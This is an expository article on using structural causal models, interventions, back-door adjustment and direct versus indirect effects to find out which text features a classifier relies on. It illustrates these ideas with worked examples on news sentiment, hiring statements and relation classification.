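# Structural causal models for finding out which features of a text a classifier relies on

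## The question and the vocabulary of causal graphs

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative, spam or not spam, or one of several diagnoses. Most classifiers today are either language models fine-tuned for the task, meaning trained further on labelled examples of it, or general language models given the text and an instruction to name its class. The output is a class, or a probability for each class. Test data show how often the output is right, but not which features of the text produced it. Structural causal models, a formalism for reasoning about the effects of treatments and policies, make this question precise, and researchers have applied them to classifiers since about 2019.

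*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that sorts news articles by sentiment. The example article is a commentary on Donald Trump's State of the Union address, which calls the performance "masterful" and the man "petty, angry, vindictive and deceptive". Suppose that articles naming Trump tend to get negative predictions, and that they also use harsher adjectives. The classifier might be relying on his name, which would suggest political bias, but a classifier that relied on the adjectives and ignored the name would produce the same pattern. The question is which of the two this classifier uses.

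### Why correlations, word scores and probes do not settle it

Comparing a classifier's predictions for articles with and without the politician can suggest that it relies on his name when it doesn't. Suppose 80 of 100 articles about him are harshly worded, compared with 20 of 100 articles about other people. A classifier that responds only to harsh wording will label 80% of the articles about him negative and 20% of the others. The gap is 60 percentage points, even though changing only the name would not change any prediction. Here, looking at harsh and mild articles separately would show that the name has no effect. But real articles about a politician also differ from others in topic, in the other people they mention, and in many ways that nobody has listed.

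Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a test case with a known answer. They trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar didn't change its prediction. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0. When the colours were evenly balanced between the classes, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of zero.

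Another common check gives each word of the text a score. Some scores come from attention weights, the numbers in a language model that control how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. Others come from removing or replacing words and seeing how the prediction changes. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) object in their survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, that attention can mislead and generally covers only individual words, and that the replacement methods often produce implausible texts.

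The way a score is calculated can also introduce a causal confusion. Shapley values, a popular family of scores, credit each input with what it adds to the prediction, averaged over the orders in which the inputs could be added. Calculating them requires predictions with some inputs missing, and so a rule for filling the gaps. One rule uses values that are likely given the inputs that remain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this confuses observing a value with setting it. Under that rule, the politician's name can receive credit in a model that ignores it, because the name makes harsh adjectives more likely. They recommend filling the gaps without regard to the remaining inputs. The dispute continues, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents their position alongside that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who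 object that filling gaps this way tests the model on inputs that never occur in the data.

Neither rule helps much when the feature is the politician an article is about. Feder and colleagues note in *CausaLM* that even with his name deleted throughout, a second classifier could probably still predict whom the article is about. The feature is spread over the text, so a score for his name covers only part of it.

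The remaining check is to look inside the model with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text, such as the tense of the main verb, from the vectors with which the model represents that text. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that step in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one of their networks, a probe still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% by guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training.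 With random starting vectors and the full training set, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it. In the language model BERT, probes could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%. Yet after this information was deleted, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose very slightly from 94.0%. The deletion was in the last layer, so earlier layers may still have used phrase boundaries. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not track how much the deletion hurt word prediction. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) cites earlier work in which probes trained on randomised labels often did about as well on certain tasks as probes trained on the real ones, which suggests that probes themselves learn some of what they appear to find in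 the model.

### Structural causal models and interventions

Each of the three checks either relies on co-occurrence, in the data or in the model's vectors, or changes words without identifying which feature the change represents. But the question about the news classifier is what it would have predicted if the adjectives had been different. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that data alone cannot answer such questions, however much there is, because a probability distribution doesn't specify how it would change under an outside intervention. Someone therefore has to supply causal assumptions. A structural causal model expresses these assumptions as a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term, with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects.

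A small model of the news example has four equations. B stands for background circumstances, such as the outlet's leaning and the day's events.

- P = h(B, N₁): whether the article is about the politician
- A = k(P, B, N₂): whether its adjectives are harsh
- X = g(P, A, N₃): the text
- prediction = f(X)

The N's are noise terms, which stand for the other influences on each variable that the modeller leaves unexplained, such as the writer's mood or the order in which the points came to mind. The equations run one way, so the one that computes A from P cannot be rearranged to compute P from A. As Pearl points out, a graph's commitments lie in the arrows it leaves out, because omitting an arrow means assuming there is no influence, while including one allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero. Modellers also usually assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. If an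 outlet has a house style that shapes the rest of the text, style therefore belongs in the model as a further feature and cannot be left in N₃.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. The notation do(A = harsh) means replacing the equation for A with the constant "harsh" and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into A, so the politician no longer affects the adjectives. Selecting the harsh articles is different. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) describes selection as filtering to a sub-population, whereas an intervention changes the distribution itself.

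Filtering and intervention can give very different results on the same 200 articles. A classifier that goes only by the politician calls 80 of the 100 harsh articles negative and 20 of the 100 mild ones. If someone rewrites all 200 articles harshly, it calls 100 of them negative, and it also calls 100 negative if they are all rewritten mildly. Filtering therefore puts the influence of the adjectives at 60 percentage points, while the intervention correctly puts it at zero.

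### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose we want to measure the effect of the adjectives on the prediction. The politician is a confounder because he affects both the adjectives and, through the topics and other people that come up with him, the rest of the text, which also affects the prediction. If we instead want to measure the politician's effect on the prediction, the adjectives are a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome that carries part of the effect. The relevant confounder is then the outlet's leaning, since it influences both whom the outlet covers and how harshly it writes.

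A collider is a common effect of two variables. It introduces no bias by itself, but holding it fixed makes its causes correlated, even if they were independent before. Pearl gives the example of two coins. If we know that at least one shows tails and then see heads on one, the other must show tails. For the news data, suppose that whether an article was about the politician was independent of how harsh its adjectives were. Suppose also that the collection contained only widely shared articles, and that people shared an article if it was about him or if it was harsh. Every article in the collection about somebody else is then harsh, so the politician appears to be associated with milder wording.

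*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in film reviews. Its example is a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but horror films do so only when they are excellent, the selection will make genre and rating correlate in the data. Correlations alone do not show whether a variable is a confounder, in which case adjusting for it removes bias, or a collider, in which case adjusting for it can introduce bias.

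### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns articles in general, but often we want to know about a single article, such as whether it would have got a negative prediction had it been about somebody else. This is a counterfactual question, and Pearl's framework answers it in three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. These steps infer the noise terms from what actually happened, change the variable by an intervention, and recompute everything downstream with the noise held at the inferred values.

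A made-up linear example, modeled on one of Pearl's, shows what the steps do. Let A now be the number of harsh adjectives in an article, and let A = 2 + 4P + N, where P is 1 for articles about the politician and 0 for others, and N averages zero. Let the classifier's probability of "negative" be A/10. An article about the politician contains seven harsh adjectives, so the classifier gives it a probability of 0.7.

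1. Infer the noise: 7 = 2 + 4 + N, so N = 1. This writer used one adjective more than is usual for the subject.
2. Change the variable: set P to 0.
3. Recompute: A = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the classifier gives 0.3.

The intervention do(P = 0), averaged over all articles, would give 0.2. The counterfactual is higher because it is specific to this article and its slightly sharper writer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by the three steps and warns that the answers depend heavily on the details of the model, including how the noise enters. For example, the same article would have a different counterfactual if N multiplied the count instead of adding to it.

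### From path diagrams to language models

The geneticist Sewall Wright first paired equations with arrows in the 1920s. Economists and social scientists took up structural equations, mostly linear ones, and in the mid-1990s Pearl generalized the framework to the form used here, with arbitrary functions and the do-operator. Researchers began using it to explain classifiers much later. In 2019 Goyal and colleagues treated concepts such as "car" and "bicycle" as causes of an image and the image as the cause of the classifier's output. They defined the causal concept effect as the average change in the output when a concept is set to one value instead of another.

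Researchers began applying these ideas to language in 2020. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studied gender bias in language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between input and output. *CausaLM*, which shares two authors with the image paper, also studied features that people can name, but in text. Its method makes a language model "forget" a feature.

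### The basic graph and the true label

The graph for a text classifier is a chain: background circumstances → features → text → prediction. Arrows may also run between features, for example from the politician to the adjectives. No arrow runs directly from a feature to the prediction. This is known rather than assumed, because a fixed classifier receives only the text.

The true label is a separate node, and its place in the graph depends on how people collected the data. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sort language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. A reviewer's sentiment precedes and causes the review, so the label is a cause of the text. In parsing, linguists annotate a sentence that already exists, so the label is an effect of the text. Some tasks can go either way. For example, when the label is a writer's intention,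 the writer may state it before writing, or strangers may guess it afterwards. News sentiment seems to be one of these tasks, because the label could be the stance the journalist set out to take or the judgment of annotators who read the finished article.

The same change to a text can affect its true label and the classifier's prediction differently. Veitch and colleagues point out that a stress test, which alters a text and checks whether the output changes, examines the predicted label, while intuitions about what should happen concern the true one. Replacing "petty" and "vindictive" with kind words should change both. If substituting another politician in the article changes only the prediction, that difference needs explaining.

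### What can be computed and what cannot

Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on as many texts as they like, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. If two texts differ in exactly the way the question about a feature requires, the difference between the classifier's outputs is the effect of that feature. Goyal and colleagues note that for images, too, the step from image to output is known because one has the model, while the step from concepts to image may be as complicated as the world that produced the image.

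The difficulty therefore lies entirely in the function g. Getting the counterfactual prediction requires the counterfactual text, which the same writer would have produced on the same day had one feature been different. Nobody can write down the equation by which a journalist turns a subject and an attitude into 800 words. For some features, we can still approximate the counterfactual text fairly well. Feder and colleagues observe in *CausaLM* that one can find the adjectives in an article and replace or delete them. Changing the politician is much harder, because the topics depend on who the politician is, and a version about somebody else with everything else unchanged may not be an article that anyone would write.

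Even a small change to a text can be ambiguous. In their survey, Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether we assume that where an author lives affects what they write about, and running the classifier cannot settle that.

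## Confounders, mediators and which effect is being asked about

The uncertainty over "congress" and "parliament" comes up whenever one feature of a text may influence another, and it can change the size of a feature's effect severalfold. In the news example, the effect is either 0.10 or 0.46 for the same classifier and articles, depending on one arrow in the graph.

### The causal concept effect and the observed difference

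The causal concept effect is the difference between the average predictions under two interventions on a feature C:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here X is the text, f(X) is the classifier's output, and c and c′ are two values of the feature. E is the average over everything else that varies between texts. If the classifier has several classes, f(X) is a list of probabilities and the effect is a list of changes, one per class. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect, with the feature as the treatment and the prediction as the outcome.

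Goyal and colleagues add a subscript to the expectation E to mark the process that generates the inputs, because a classifier's causal concept effect depends on that process. A feature can have a large effect on the same classifier in one newspaper's archive and a small effect in another's, if the two papers' writers have different habits.

The individual version concerns one text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define it for restaurant reviews as

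E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

where x is the actual review and u is the situation that led to it, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. The second term only requires running the classifier. The first is the counterfactual prediction, and it is still an average because the same diner could have worded the changed review in several ways. If a model includes every noise term and holds all of them fixed, only one counterfactual text remains and there is nothing left to average. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, arrange this for synthetic texts.

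The observed difference replaces the interventions with filtering:

E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c]

Anyone with a set of texts marked for the feature can subtract the classifier's average output on texts that lack it from the average on texts that have it, with no need to edit the texts. Abraham and colleagues call this difference CONEXP, for "conditional expectation", and use it as a simple baseline. The estimate is the same for every text, whatever else the text contains. It equals the causal concept effect if no common cause connects the feature with anything else the classifier uses.

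### The same articles under two graphs

Let T be 1 if an article names the politician and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if its adjectives are harsh and 0 if they are mild. Suppose that the classifier's probability of "negative" is

0.1 + 0.6A + 0.1T

and that 80% of the articles that name him are harsh, compared with 20% of the others. The average predictions are then

- for articles that name him, 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.68
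- for other articles, 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22

The observed difference is 0.46.

One explanation for the pattern is the outlet's leaning. Hostile outlets may write about him more often and also write more harshly about everybody. In that case, adding his name to an article or removing it leaves the adjectives unchanged and changes the prediction by 0.10. The other 0.36 of the observed difference comes from the harsher wording that tends to appear alongside his name.

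Alternatively, writers may choose harsher adjectives because they are writing about him, with no common cause of the subject and the adjectives. The figures of 80% and 20% then describe what writers would do if an editor assigned them the subject. Setting T to 1 throughout would give an average of 0.68 and setting it to 0 would give 0.22, so the causal concept effect is the full difference of 0.46.

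In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result about any explanation method that uses only the texts, the predictions and the values of the feature in question. For every process that generates texts, they construct a variant with one extra hidden common cause. The variant produces the same data but reverses which of two features has the larger effect. The method ranks the features the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one case. Their construction also uses a different classifier, one that responds to the hidden cause, whereas the classifier in the news example stays the same.

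### Back-door adjustment

If the outlet's leaning is the common cause and has been recorded, we can recover the effect of 0.10 without editing any articles. Suppose there are 800 articles, half from hostile outlets and half from friendly ones. Hostile outlets name the politician in 90% of their articles and friendly ones in 10%. Hostile outlets are harsh in 87.5% of their articles and friendly ones in 12.5%, whether or not the article names him.

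| Outlet | Names him? | Harsh articles | Mild articles | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | yes | 315 | 45 | 0.725 |
| Hostile | no | 35 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Friendly | yes | 5 | 35 | 0.275 |
| Friendly | no | 45 | 315 | 0.175 |

Adding up the rows gives the same 80% and 20% as before. Let L be the outlet's leaning. We compute the average prediction under do(T = t) in three steps.

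1. Split the average by outlet. It is the sum, over the values l of L, of P(L = l | do(T = t)) times the average prediction for that kind of outlet under the intervention.
2. Forcing a name into an article does not change who published it, so P(L = l | do(T = t)) is simply P(L = l), which is one half for each.
3. Among articles from one kind of outlet, nothing else connects the name with the adjectives. The articles that happen to name him can therefore stand in for articles into which someone has put his name.

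The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ P(L = l) × E[f(X) | T = t, L = l]

For t = 1 this gives 0.5 × 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.50. For t = 0 it gives 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.40. The effect is 0.10, as it should be. The observed averages come from the same four predictions with different weights. Among articles that name him, hostile outlets have a weight of 0.9, so the observed average is 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.68.

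A "back-door" path in a graph starts with an arrow into the feature whose effect we want. According to Keith and colleagues, the variables we adjust for must together block every back-door path, and none of them may be an effect of the feature. Here the only back-door path runs from T back to the outlet's leaning, then forward through the adjectives and the text to the prediction, and adjusting for the leaning blocks it.

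Adjusting for the adjectives, A, also blocks the confounding path, and in this graph A is not an effect of T. Half of all the articles are harsh, so adjusting for A gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for articles with the name and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40 for those without. This is useful when nobody knows the outlets' leanings but annotators can mark the adjectives. Papers on text classifiers often call a variable like A a confounder, although strictly it only lies on a path from a confounder.

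The table also contains evidence about the disputed arrow. Within each kind of outlet, articles are equally harsh with and without the politician, which suggests that his name does not affect the adjectives, provided that leaning is the only common cause. This comparison requires the column for outlets. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the common causes for natural images, so they doubt that back-door adjustment can be trusted there. They add that conditioning on the image itself does not solve the problem, because the image is an effect of the concepts. The same applies to text, because the politician cannot change if every word stays the same.

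### Direct and indirect effects

Now suppose the arrow runs from the politician to the adjectives and there is no common cause. Adjusting for the adjectives still gives 0.10, because the arithmetic does not depend on the arrow. But 0.10 is now only the part of the effect of naming him that does not pass through the adjectives.

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) precisely separates the two kinds of effect using an article that is about one person but has the adjectives it would have had if it were about another. A₁ denotes the adjectives an article would have if it named the politician, and A₀ denotes those it would have if it did not.

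- The total effect changes T and lets the adjectives follow: 0.68 − 0.22 = 0.46.
- The natural direct effect changes T but keeps the adjectives at A₀. The average prediction is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.32, so the effect is 0.32 − 0.22 = 0.10.
- The natural indirect effect leaves T at 0 but changes the adjectives from A₀ to A₁. The average is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, so the effect is 0.58 − 0.22 = 0.36.

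The two parts add up to the total only because this classifier adds the contributions of the name and the adjectives. Take a classifier for which they interact, with a probability of "negative" of

0.1 + 0.1T + 0.4A + 0.3TA

His name now adds 0.1 to a mild article and 0.4 to a harsh one. These are controlled direct effects, measured with the mediator fixed at one value for every article. The natural direct effect is their average, weighted by how often articles about other people are mild or harsh, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The natural indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total effect is 0.58, so 0.18 of it is in neither the natural direct nor the natural indirect effect.

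Pearl's theorem accounts for this remainder. The total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, in which an article that named him stops doing so but keeps its adjectives. That reverse effect is −0.34, more than twice the size of the forward effect of 0.16, because most articles about him are harsh and his name matters more in harsh articles. The total effect is therefore 0.24 − (−0.34) = 0.58. A report that "the direct effect is 0.16" needs to specify the direction of the change. Pearl also points out that the indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding the adjectives fixed blocks the path through them, but no variable can be held fixed to block only the direct path.

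The arrow matters even more for single articles. The first classifier gives a harsh article about the politician 0.8, and 0.7 if we remove him and keep the adjectives. If the adjectives can change with the subject, we need to know whether this writer would have been harsh about anybody. Suppose that a fifth of articles would be harsh whoever the subject was, a fifth would be mild whoever it was, and three fifths would be harsh only about him. Then three quarters of the harsh articles about him would have been mild about somebody else, and their prediction would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. The prediction for the other quarter would fall only to 0.7. The average change is −0.55 for harsh articles about him, −0.10 for mild ones, and −0.46 over both groups.

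Other mixtures of writers fit the same percentages. If writers' harshness about him were independent of their harshness about others, the average change would be −0.58 for the harsh articles and +0.02 for the mild ones, but the overall average would still be −0.46. So we can sometimes determine an average effect from the graph and the data without being able to determine the individual effects.

### Which features to hold fixed

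We hold a confounder fixed because, if it varied along with the feature, we would credit the feature with changes it does not cause. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the feature's effect that passes through it. We therefore let a mediator change with the intervention when we estimate a total effect, and hold it fixed only when we estimate a direct effect.

Gat and colleagues apply the rules to a classifier that suggests diagnoses from patients' messages. In their graph, one disease causes a cough and a loss of taste, and another causes a sore throat. A severe cough can also cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. Measuring the effect of the cough always requires holding the loss of taste fixed, because the two share a cause.

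Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite one message with a milder cough. When they told it to keep the sore throat and loss of taste unchanged, it changed only the sentences about the cough, which suits a direct effect. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste unchanged and mentioned that a cough can affect the throat. One rewritten message left the sore throat nearly as it was, and another reduced it to a slight soreness. Either could be right for a particular patient, but for an average, the two kinds of message must occur as often as the graph's probabilities require. If a milder cough would ease the sore throat in 60% of such patients, it should ease in 60% of the messages. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get these proportions wrong and suggest reweighting the rewritten texts.

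Analysts should never adjust for a collider, and the one they are most likely to be tempted to adjust for is the true label. In Gat and colleagues' graph for restaurant reviews, food, service, ambiance and noise all affect the star rating. With invented numbers, suppose food and service are each good in half of the reviews, independently of each other. Reviewers give five stars if both are good, three if only one is, and one if neither is. A classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.1, plus 0.4 if the food is good and 0.4 if the service is good, so good food raises it by 0.4.

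An analyst might compare only reviews with the same rating, hoping to see what the classifier does beyond tracking the rating. Every three-star review describes either good food and bad service or bad food and good service. The classifier gives all of them 0.5, so food seems to have no effect. Five-star and one-star reviews do not help, because food never varies within either group.

A mediator can also be a collider. If the politician and the outlet's leaning both affect the adjectives, mild articles about him will come disproportionately from friendly outlets. Comparing mild articles with and without his name would then mix his direct effect with whatever else friendly outlets do differently, unless the analyst also adjusts for leaning. Editing the name in an article while leaving its adjectives alone avoids this problem, because the outlet stays the same.

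### What "direct" means when everything passes through the text

In a text classifier, a feature's direct effect is the part that does not pass through the other features someone has chosen to list and hold fixed. In medicine, a direct effect can be one with no known intermediate step, but a text classifier has no such effects because it receives only the text. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes in general terms a direct effect that does not pass through a variable Z but still passes through another variable V.

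The direct effect therefore depends on what is on the list. Suppose that articles about the politician also bring in particular topics, such as immigration, and that 0.07 of the 0.10 comes from the classifier's response to those topics. The direct effect is 0.10 when the list contains only the adjectives, but 0.03 when it also contains the topics. Adding the other people in the article may reduce it further. If the list fixed every word, the direct effect would be zero for every feature and every classifier. So a small direct effect may mean that the classifier hardly responds to the feature, or only that the list contains most of what the feature consists of.

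According to the 2012 paper, anyone who uses a natural direct effect should also explain how the intervention could be carried out. For text, one could take an article about somebody else and make it about the politician, keeping the adjectives as harsh or mild as they were. But the paper also gives an example in which its framework leaves the effect undefined, because it isn't specified whether the direct effect starts before or after an intermediate variable. Topics could cause the same problem. If the politician determines the topic, and the topic shapes both the adjectives and the rest of the article, then "his effect apart from the adjectives" could mean keeping the adjectives that suit the old topic or those that suit the new one.

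Papers use the name "causal concept effect" for more than one of these quantities. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the concepts are first drawn together, and the intervention then overwrites one concept and leaves the others as drawn. They state this as an assumption and note that it can fail when concepts exclude one another. Feder and colleagues make the same assumption in *CausaLM*. The dashed line between the politician and the adjectives in their graph may mean a common cause or an influence of one on the other. Under this intervention, the effect of the politician is 0.10 in both cases, because the adjectives do not change. Toker and colleagues instead pass each change on to every feature downstream, which would give 0.46 if the politician influences the adjectives.

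Abraham and colleagues' causal graph for restaurant reviews has no arrows among the four aspects of a meal, so the total effect of an aspect is the same as its direct effect relative to the other three.

### When each effect is wanted

Toker and colleagues include a synthetic set of CV-style statements in which gender affects the hiring label only through other features, such as education and work experience. The statements also convey the applicant's gender, so a classifier could respond to it directly even though gender has no direct effect on the label.

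Suppose, again with invented numbers, that female applicants have on average two years less recorded experience than otherwise similar men because of career patterns in that labour market. A classifier adds 0.05 to the probability of "qualified" for each year of experience and ignores every other sign of gender. Being a woman rather than a man then has a total effect of −0.10 on that probability, all of it through experience, and a direct effect of zero.

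The direct effect is the one to estimate when asking whether the classifier treats two applicants with the same record differently. It is easier to approximate than the total effect, because one can change the name and pronouns in a statement and leave the career alone. Finding out how the classifier carries differences in people's careers into its decisions requires the total effect. This depends on what an applicant's education and jobs would have been had their gender been different, which cannot be learned even with full access to the classifier. The total effect would fall to zero if the company used the same classifier in a labour market without the gap in experience.

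A total effect of zero can also hide a direct effect. A second classifier might weight experience in the same way but add 0.10 to women's scores. Gender would then have a direct effect of +0.10, an indirect effect of −0.10 and a total effect of zero. An auditor who measured only the total effect would conclude that gender makes no difference, although changing the name on any single statement would change its score.

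An editor worried about political bias in the news classifier probably wants the direct effect of the politician, with the adjectives held fixed. A researcher predicting how the share of negative labels will change when the politician enters the news wants the total effect, which includes the effect through the adjectives. Neither effect alone shows that the classifier is making a mistake.

### Averaging signed changes and averaging their sizes

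Either effect, total or direct, can be summarised over many texts in more than one way. Suppose adding the politician's name raises the probability of "negative" by 0.3 in articles about immigration and lowers it by 0.3 in articles about the economy, and the two topics are equally common. The average change is zero, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.3. The average change correctly predicts that the overall share of negative labels will stay about the same, while the average size shows that the classifier responds strongly to his name.

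The choice can reverse a ranking of features. If another feature raises every prediction by 0.1, it ranks first by the signed average and second by the average size.

Abraham and colleagues separate three questions, each with its own quantity: what a change does to one text, what it does on average, and how large a feature's average effect is regardless of direction. They take absolute values for the third because the effect of changing food from bad to good is exactly minus the effect of changing it from good to bad, so adding up all the possible changes would give zero for every feature. But they take the absolute value only after averaging over texts, so the politician's name in the example above would still score zero.

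Toker and colleagues compute summaries of both kinds. Their importance score for a feature averages the effect over texts, takes absolute values, adds them up over the classes, and then averages over the possible changes of the feature. Their sensitivity score takes absolute values for each text before averaging over texts. In a task with two classes, the name would have an importance of zero and a sensitivity of 0.6, since both class probabilities move by 0.3. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues also add up absolute changes over the classes after averaging. They call the result the causal concept effect, a term Goyal and colleagues use for the signed difference, so values under that name in the two papers are not directly comparable.

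Taking absolute values text by text can make a feature with no effect appear to have one when the counterfactual texts are imperfect. Suppose that rewriting an article introduces accidental changes of wording that move the prediction up by 0.05 half the time and down by 0.05 the other half. For a feature with no effect, the signed average is close to zero, but the average size is 0.05. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations built from approximate counterfactuals rank effects correctly on average, but they assume that the errors average out to zero, and errors don't cancel this way when absolute values are averaged.

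The average effect also depends on which texts are included. Suppose the outlet's leaning is again the common cause, and the classifier is the one for which the name and the adjectives interact. Adding or removing the name changes the prediction by 0.34 on average for the articles that name him, most of which are harsh, and by 0.16 for the others. The average over all 800 articles is 0.25. The estimate that Toker and colleagues use corresponds to this overall average, because it sets the feature to both values in every test text, regardless of the text's original value.

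## Changing syntax, meaning and surface wording separately

In the news example, an editor can replace the harsh adjectives and leave the rest of the article alone. Syntax and meaning can't be separated by choosing which words to replace, because one word can contribute to both. In "They drank wine produced by wineries", "produced" links the wineries to the wine grammatically and also conveys that the wineries made it. An experimenter who wants to change syntax or meaning without changing the other needs to define syntax so that sentences with different meanings can share it.

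Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define syntax as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same sequence, but only the first makes sense. "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning of the first question and changes the sequence. Shaib and colleagues chose this definition because one sequence can carry many meanings, but they acknowledge that completely separating syntax from meaning is difficult in practice.

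Three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 were fine-tuned on statements that linked pairs of names, such as a city and its country, with a different sequence of parts of speech for each kind of link. The largest model completed 94% of the statements correctly in the original wording and 93% when antonyms reversed their meaning. When a statement about one kind of link used the wording that belonged to another kind, accuracy fell to 40%. The model therefore depended heavily on the form of the statement and very little on the relation it expressed. Accuracy was only 13% when random words filled the same sequence of parts of speech, so the sequence alone was not enough for the model to complete the statements reliably.

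Shaib and colleagues also tested sentiment classification, looking at the syntax of the instruction rather than that of the text to be classified. When they reworded the instructions using synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time for "in-domain" instructions and 36% for the others. This gap is harder to interpret because they counted an instruction as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Some of the gap would therefore appear in any model that repeats its mistakes after a slight rewording.

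Few people would write "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Researchers who want more natural texts have to let some aspects of syntax and meaning change together, so it matters which aspects their edits hold fixed.

### Relation classification

A relation classifier predicts the relation that a text expresses between two marked words or phrases, called entities. In the sentence about wine, the entities are "wine" and "wineries" and the correct class is Product-Producer. Zhang, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification*, draw a causal graph for this task. An unspecified confounder influences two features, the syntactic structure around an entity and the semantic path between the two entities. Both features influence the outcome Y through the text, which is the mediator. Following the graph, one intervenes on one feature and records how Y changes.

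Zhang and colleagues produce the changed texts with two procedures. One of them, SynCo, uses a syntactic dependency graph, which links words that depend on each other grammatically. It takes wording from a randomly chosen training sentence with a different label. In their example, that sentence is "They bought the grapes from farms", labelled Entity-Origin.

1. Score how central each entity is in its graph. The score averages three measures: how many lines meet at the word, how close it is to the other words, and how often it lies on the shortest route between two of them. For "wine" these are 2, 1.11 and 0.6, which average 1.24. "Grapes" scores 1.17, and "wineries" and "farms" both score 0.56.
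2. Pair entities from the two sentences that have similar scores. "Wine" and "grapes" differ by 0.07, below the threshold of 0.2, so they form a pair. "Wine" and "farms" differ by 0.68 and do not.
3. Compare the grammatical features of the paired words. For "wine" and "grapes" the similarity is 0.877, which is high enough to continue.
4. Replace a neighbour of the original entity with a neighbour of the same part of speech from the other sentence. The verb next to "grapes" is "bought", which scores 1.74. "Wine" has two verbs, "drank" at 1.17 and "produced" at 1.24. "Produced" is closer, so "bought" replaces it.
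5. Attach the label of the other sentence. The result is "They drank wine bought from wineries", with the label Entity-Origin.
6. Run the trained classifier on the new text and keep the text only if the prediction has changed.

The pairing of "wine" with "grapes" accounts only for the new verb. "By" presumably becomes "from" because "wineries" and "farms" also form a pair.

SemCo uses a semantic dependency graph, which links words by their roles in the sentence's meaning, and replaces the shortest path between the two entities. It averages the word vectors along this path in each of two sentences and, if the averages are similar enough, puts the second path in place of the first. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, combining "Wine is in the bottle" (Content-Container) with "Letter is from the city" (Entity-Origin) would give "Wine is from the bottle". SemCo then repeats the same check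 with the trained classifier.

Zhang and colleagues generate the new texts to add them to the training data. On PubMed, a set of biomedical texts, a recurrent network called PA-LSTM classified pairs of entities into five classes. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.4% with SynCo alone, 79.7% with SemCo alone, and 80.0% with both. The accuracy of R-BERT, a stronger classifier built on a pretrained language model, rose from 84.2% to 85.8%. When the classifiers were trained on news and tested on broadcast conversations, PA-LSTM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 48.5 to 52.6, but R-BERT's rose only from 68.5 to 69.0.

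So the texts are useful for training, at least for weaker classifiers. But the gains do not show how much any classifier relies on syntax or on meaning, because Zhang and colleagues never use their graph to estimate an effect. The texts that pass the check could not provide an estimate either, because the check keeps only edits that change the classifier's prediction. If 30 of 100 edits change the prediction, the rate of change is 30%, but among the 30 texts that remain after the check it is 100%, as it would be for every classifier.

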